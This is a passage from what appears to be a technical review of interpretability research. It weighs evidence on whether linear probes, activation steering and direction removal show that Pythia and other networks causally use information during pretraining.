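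The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards at every size. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the random average. Four of the other five effects were negative, all at step 1,000 or 2,000. The only positive one was for the 12B model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000.

About two of 48 independent comparisons should fall outside that range by chance, so the positive result means little. The negative results are harder to dismiss, since only about 0.3 of the 12 earliest comparisons should fall that far below zero by chance. But they are weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because the pattern became apparent only after the results were in.

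The model's own answers improved slowly. In the 12B model, the AUROC of its answer score rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end. Xun concludes that information becomes readable first, then shows in the output, and only later, if ever, responds to steering. But the probes had already reached their ceiling at the first checkpoint, so the sweep could not have found a different order.

Xun leaves out step 0 and reports no scores on control labels, so the probes may be detecting differences in the prompts that can be decoded even from random weights. Steering along the direction such a probe finds would do nothing if the network had not learned to connect those differences with the answer.

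The relative size of the edit also changed during training. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so a push of length 1 went from 26 times that size to less than half of it. The small push does not by itself explain the null results, because $\lambda$ cancels out in the proportional approximation above when the random pushes have the same length, and Xun found flat responses at every strength tested. The results leave open how the network responds to much larger edits.

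Xun also divides each steering effect by the size of the natural component and finds that the ratio stays below 0.11% while the component grows. Xun infers that the network uses the direction less and less. This is weak evidence, because the ratio would fall as the component grew even if the network's response to steering stayed the same.

### Large edits that repaired errors

Ravulapalli and Chadha found much stronger effects with their prompts that pair names with tasks. When a model answered a trial wrongly, they added a vector to its activation, pointing from the model's answer to a target answer. They built the vector from the probe's weights for the two answers and made it half as long as the activation. The target was either the correct answer or the probe's best guess. The table shows how many errors each edit corrected.

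| Model and step | Errors | Correct target | Probe's target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

By step 8,000, edits with the correct target already repaired 80% of Pythia-1.4B's errors. Edits with the probe's target repaired 183 fewer errors. The two edits are identical whenever the probe guesses correctly, so the probe must have guessed wrongly on at least 61% of the errors.

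Assuming that edits towards a wrong answer repaired no more errors than random edits did, the probe must have guessed correctly on at least about 61% of errors at the last checkpoint. Better guesses therefore explain at least part of the rise from 56 repairs to 174. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that they cannot use their saved totals to fully separate the effect of better guesses from that of a network that responds more strongly to the edit.

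Counts of repaired answers also leave out the correct answers that the edit spoiled. Over all 400 trials at step 8,000, steering towards the probe's target lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. If these are the same trials as in the table, as the matching error counts suggest, the edit repaired 56 answers and spoiled about 63 of the 102 correct ones. At the last checkpoint, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% and spoiled only about two correct answers.

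### What the two studies leave unsettled

Pythia-6.9B appears in both studies at the same steps, with very different results.

| | Xun | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Four families of short-answer prompts | Recalling which task belongs to a name |
| Length of edit | 1 | Half the activation's length |
| Direction | One per probe | From the given answer to a target answer |
| Outcome | Average change in answer score | Errors repaired |
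| Step 8,000 | 0.80 standard deviations above random | 98 of 214, against 7 for random |
| Step 143,000 | 0.45 standard deviations above random | 159 of 182, against 15 for random |

The edits probably differed greatly in size. If the 4,096 numbers in Pythia-6.9B's residual stream had a typical magnitude of 1, the vector's length would be 64. Half of that would be 32 times the length of Xun's edit.

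A large edit might succeed because the network responds only when the activation crosses some threshold. It might also push the activation into a range that never occurs in normal use, where the response is weak evidence of how the network ordinarily finds its answer. A larger effect than that of a random direction of the same length does not rule this out. The conflicting results could equally come from differences between the tasks, or from choosing a separate direction for each wrong answer instead of one direction for every prompt. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to run both tasks with the same edits, scaled to the natural spread of the activations at each checkpoint.

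### A better probe or greater use

Even with the correct target, Ravulapalli and Chadha's edits relied on the weights of a probe trained on the checkpoint being tested. Repairs could therefore have jumped from 9 to 239 because Pythia-1.4B began to use the information, or because the probe began to find the right direction.

Suppose that a push of length 1 along the direction the network actually uses raises the answer's score by $k_t$ at checkpoint $t$. If the fresh probe's direction lies at an angle $\varphi_t$ to it, and the network ignores the rest of the push, the effect is

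$$e_t = \lambda\,k_t\cos\varphi_t.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, two quite different histories give the same steering curve:

| What changes | Early $k_t$ and angle | Early effect | Late $k_t$ and angle | Late effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe improves | 1.0, 80° | 0.17 | 1.0, 30° | 0.87 |
| The network uses the direction more | 0.2, 30° | 0.17 | 1.0, 30° | 0.87 |

In another set of trials on Pythia-1.4B, the probe's first choice was correct on 23% of the model's errors at both step 1,000 and step 8,000, and on 83% at the end of training. The probe's guesses therefore did not improve between steps 1,000 and 8,000, while the success rate of edits with the correct target rose from 3% to 80%. This favours the explanation that the network came to make more use of the information the probe reads, but it is not decisive, because a probe's weight vectors can improve without changing which answer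 the probe ranks first.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the same ambiguity. She, Li and colleagues had already steered checkpoints of the language model CrystalCoder towards six emotions when Xun described the development of steering during training as unmeasured. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could express anger earlier when prompted. They extracted a new direction at each checkpoint and say that noise dominated the early directions. Steering may therefore have started to work only when their method first found a clean direction for anger.

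High probe accuracy does not guarantee a small angle either, because many directions can separate the same classes. Arora and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a direction for swaps on 29 grammatical tasks. The table gives their results for the fully trained Pythia-1B. The effect is the average change in the log odds of the source's answer over the original answer. The last column adjusts the effect for how well each method could force arbitrary outputs.

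| Method | Effect | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction trained to maximise the swap's effect | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Linear discriminant analysis gives the best separating direction when the classes are normally distributed with the same spread, yet swapping along its direction had less than a tenth of the effect of swapping along the probe's. This is perhaps partly because the method has to estimate how all the activation components vary together, and 400 training examples are few for that. Training a direction on the swap itself gave by far the largest raw effect, but much of this came from the method's ability to impose outputs. The ordinary probe did better once Arora and colleagues adjusted for that ability.

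A researcher can estimate part of the angle by training two probes on separate halves of the data at each checkpoint. If the probes' errors are independent and equally large, each probe's direction has a cosine of about $\sqrt c$ with the direction they share, where $c$ is the cosine between the two probes' directions. In the first history above, $c$ would rise from 0.03 to 0.75, while in the second it would stay at 0.75. This check detects noise in the probe but would miss an error common to both halves. Reusing one direction at every checkpoint would keep the probe constant but add the effects of representation drift.

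Some interventions don't need a direction. Dahiya and Blondin took a late attention head that suppresses the repeated name and copied its weights into the early checkpoint with the worst accuracy. In three sizes of Pythia, this recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement the model would eventually make. Much of the early network could therefore use the head's output before the head had developed.

### Removing too little, or in the wrong place

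Removing a probe's direction from an activation can leave the information intact. Suppose an activation stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. If the network uses only the second copy, its output does not change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network did not use $y$.

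*Refit the Probe* found that after one direction was removed from networks trained to track parity, permutations and bracket depth, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. The study then removed one direction after another until linear probes fell to chance or the limit of 100 directions was reached. On parity and permutations, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was removed. Removing the larger sets eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

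The bracket depth results show why the random comparison is necessary. The activations had only 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones was enough to reduce performance by between 31% and 64%.

In a checkpoint sweep, this weakness could make a network appear to start using its encoding of the board later than it did. If the network encoded the board redundantly at first and later concentrated it in a few directions, removing one direction would do more damage at later checkpoints, even if the network had relied on the encoding throughout.

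An edit can also come too late in the computation. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets of many types in the right order. They probed for the nesting depth and for the distance between brackets in the hierarchy. The depth probe's score levelled off by training step 5,000, at about the same time as the network's accuracy.

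In the finished networks, removing the depth direction had no effect, and neither did removing two directions for distance, whereas removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197 on average. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener, accuracy fell by 0.967. Blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014.

They conclude that the network encodes depth and distance without relying on those directions in the residual stream. However, the probes used the output of the last block, where an edit can no longer affect attention. When they removed eight dimensions of the same kind from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the correct opener fell by 0.778, so the network did appear to use these directions at an earlier stage. The distance probe was also weak, with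 a correlation of only 0.35 between predicted and true distances, so removing its directions was a poor test of whether the network uses distance.

The right place for an edit can also differ between training runs. One of their networks did the matching in its first attention layer instead of its second. A null result from a single site is therefore hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that two kinds of activation edit failed to isolate how models carry digits in addition, and notes that such failures do not show that the information is absent.

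### Influence without decodability

Activations can also affect the output when probes recover little information from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts squares and rectangles. They took a picture of two objects, removed one object from a copy, and replaced the remaining object's activation in the copy with its activation from the original. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though linear probes recovered the count only weakly from such activations. In the last layers, probes recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but the swap had no effect.

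The late activations probably had no influence because the model had already gathered the count in a separate summary vector, which it uses for its answer. The middle-layer result is less clear because Huang and Chang swapped whole vectors, which could have carried traces of the second object other than a count. With three objects, replacing the remaining object's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

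Nadaf (2026) reports a related pattern for function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. A function vector is the average difference between a language model's activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task, such as giving a word's opposite. To test whether the answer was already decodable, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output map to its earlier layers.

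In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens did not put the right answer among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at any layer. The opposite pattern occurred in only three combinations. A small nonlinear probe then decoded the answer in five of the ten, so the mismatch in those five depended on the choice of decoder. In the other five, the steering vector may act as an instruction to compute the answer, and the answer need not be present until later layers carry out that instruction. A checkpoint sweep that probed only for the answer would not detect such an instruction forming.

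Decoding can also succeed where steering fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers several model families, reports that nonlinear probes scored above 0.7 on five families of facts in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, while steering there had no effect. A linear measure of how well each concept lined up with the model's output was zero at that layer. Across concepts, the peak value of this measure predicted steering success well.

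### Whether decoding comes before behaviour

Some studies compare a fresh probe's curve with the network's own accuracy and infer that the network holds information before it can use it. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks, including addition, sorting and parity. At the last checkpoint before a network reached 50% accuracy on a task, linear probes could often predict the correct output tokens with accuracy well above 50%.

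The network's accuracy counts only completely correct answers, while the probe's accuracy counts each correct token. For parity, the answers are "ODD" and "EVEN", which the network writes letter by letter. If the two answers are equally common, a probe that guessed the first letter at random and predicted the remaining letters correctly would get about 86% of the letters right. In the smallest network, the parity probe scored 87% and the network 49%, so the difference in scoring alone could explain nearly all of the gap.

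When copying five digits, the same network got no answers right, while the probe got 81% of tokens right. If errors were independent, a model with that token accuracy would copy about 35% of sequences correctly, so the difference between scoring tokens and scoring whole sequences cannot explain this gap. But Billa notes that some probes score highly on random weights, and did not edit activations to test whether the network uses the information the probes decode. An experiment that froze one layer during the first 1,000 steps gave inconsistent results across random seeds.

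Even when a probe succeeds where the model answers wrongly, the information may still have reached the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers. The first always has a score of 0, while the second has a score of −2 when the first answer is correct and −1 when the second is. The model always chooses the first answer, but the correct one can be determined from the second answer's score. In a test on 193 errors by the final Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the last activation was right 14.0% of the time and a probe on the answer scores was right 18.1% of the time, with no detectable difference in log loss.

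They also measured the delay between the two onsets directly, using every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The probe's accuracy rose to 97.2% and the model's to 61.0%, and the gap widened during training. Yet the estimated lag was only 0.061 in log10 training steps, a factor of 1.15. The 95% interval ran from a factor of 0.79, with the model's onset first, to 1.63. The data therefore give no evidence that decoding began before behaviour, but they do not exclude a moderate delay. The probe's onset is also censored at the first checkpoint, so the true delay may be longer.
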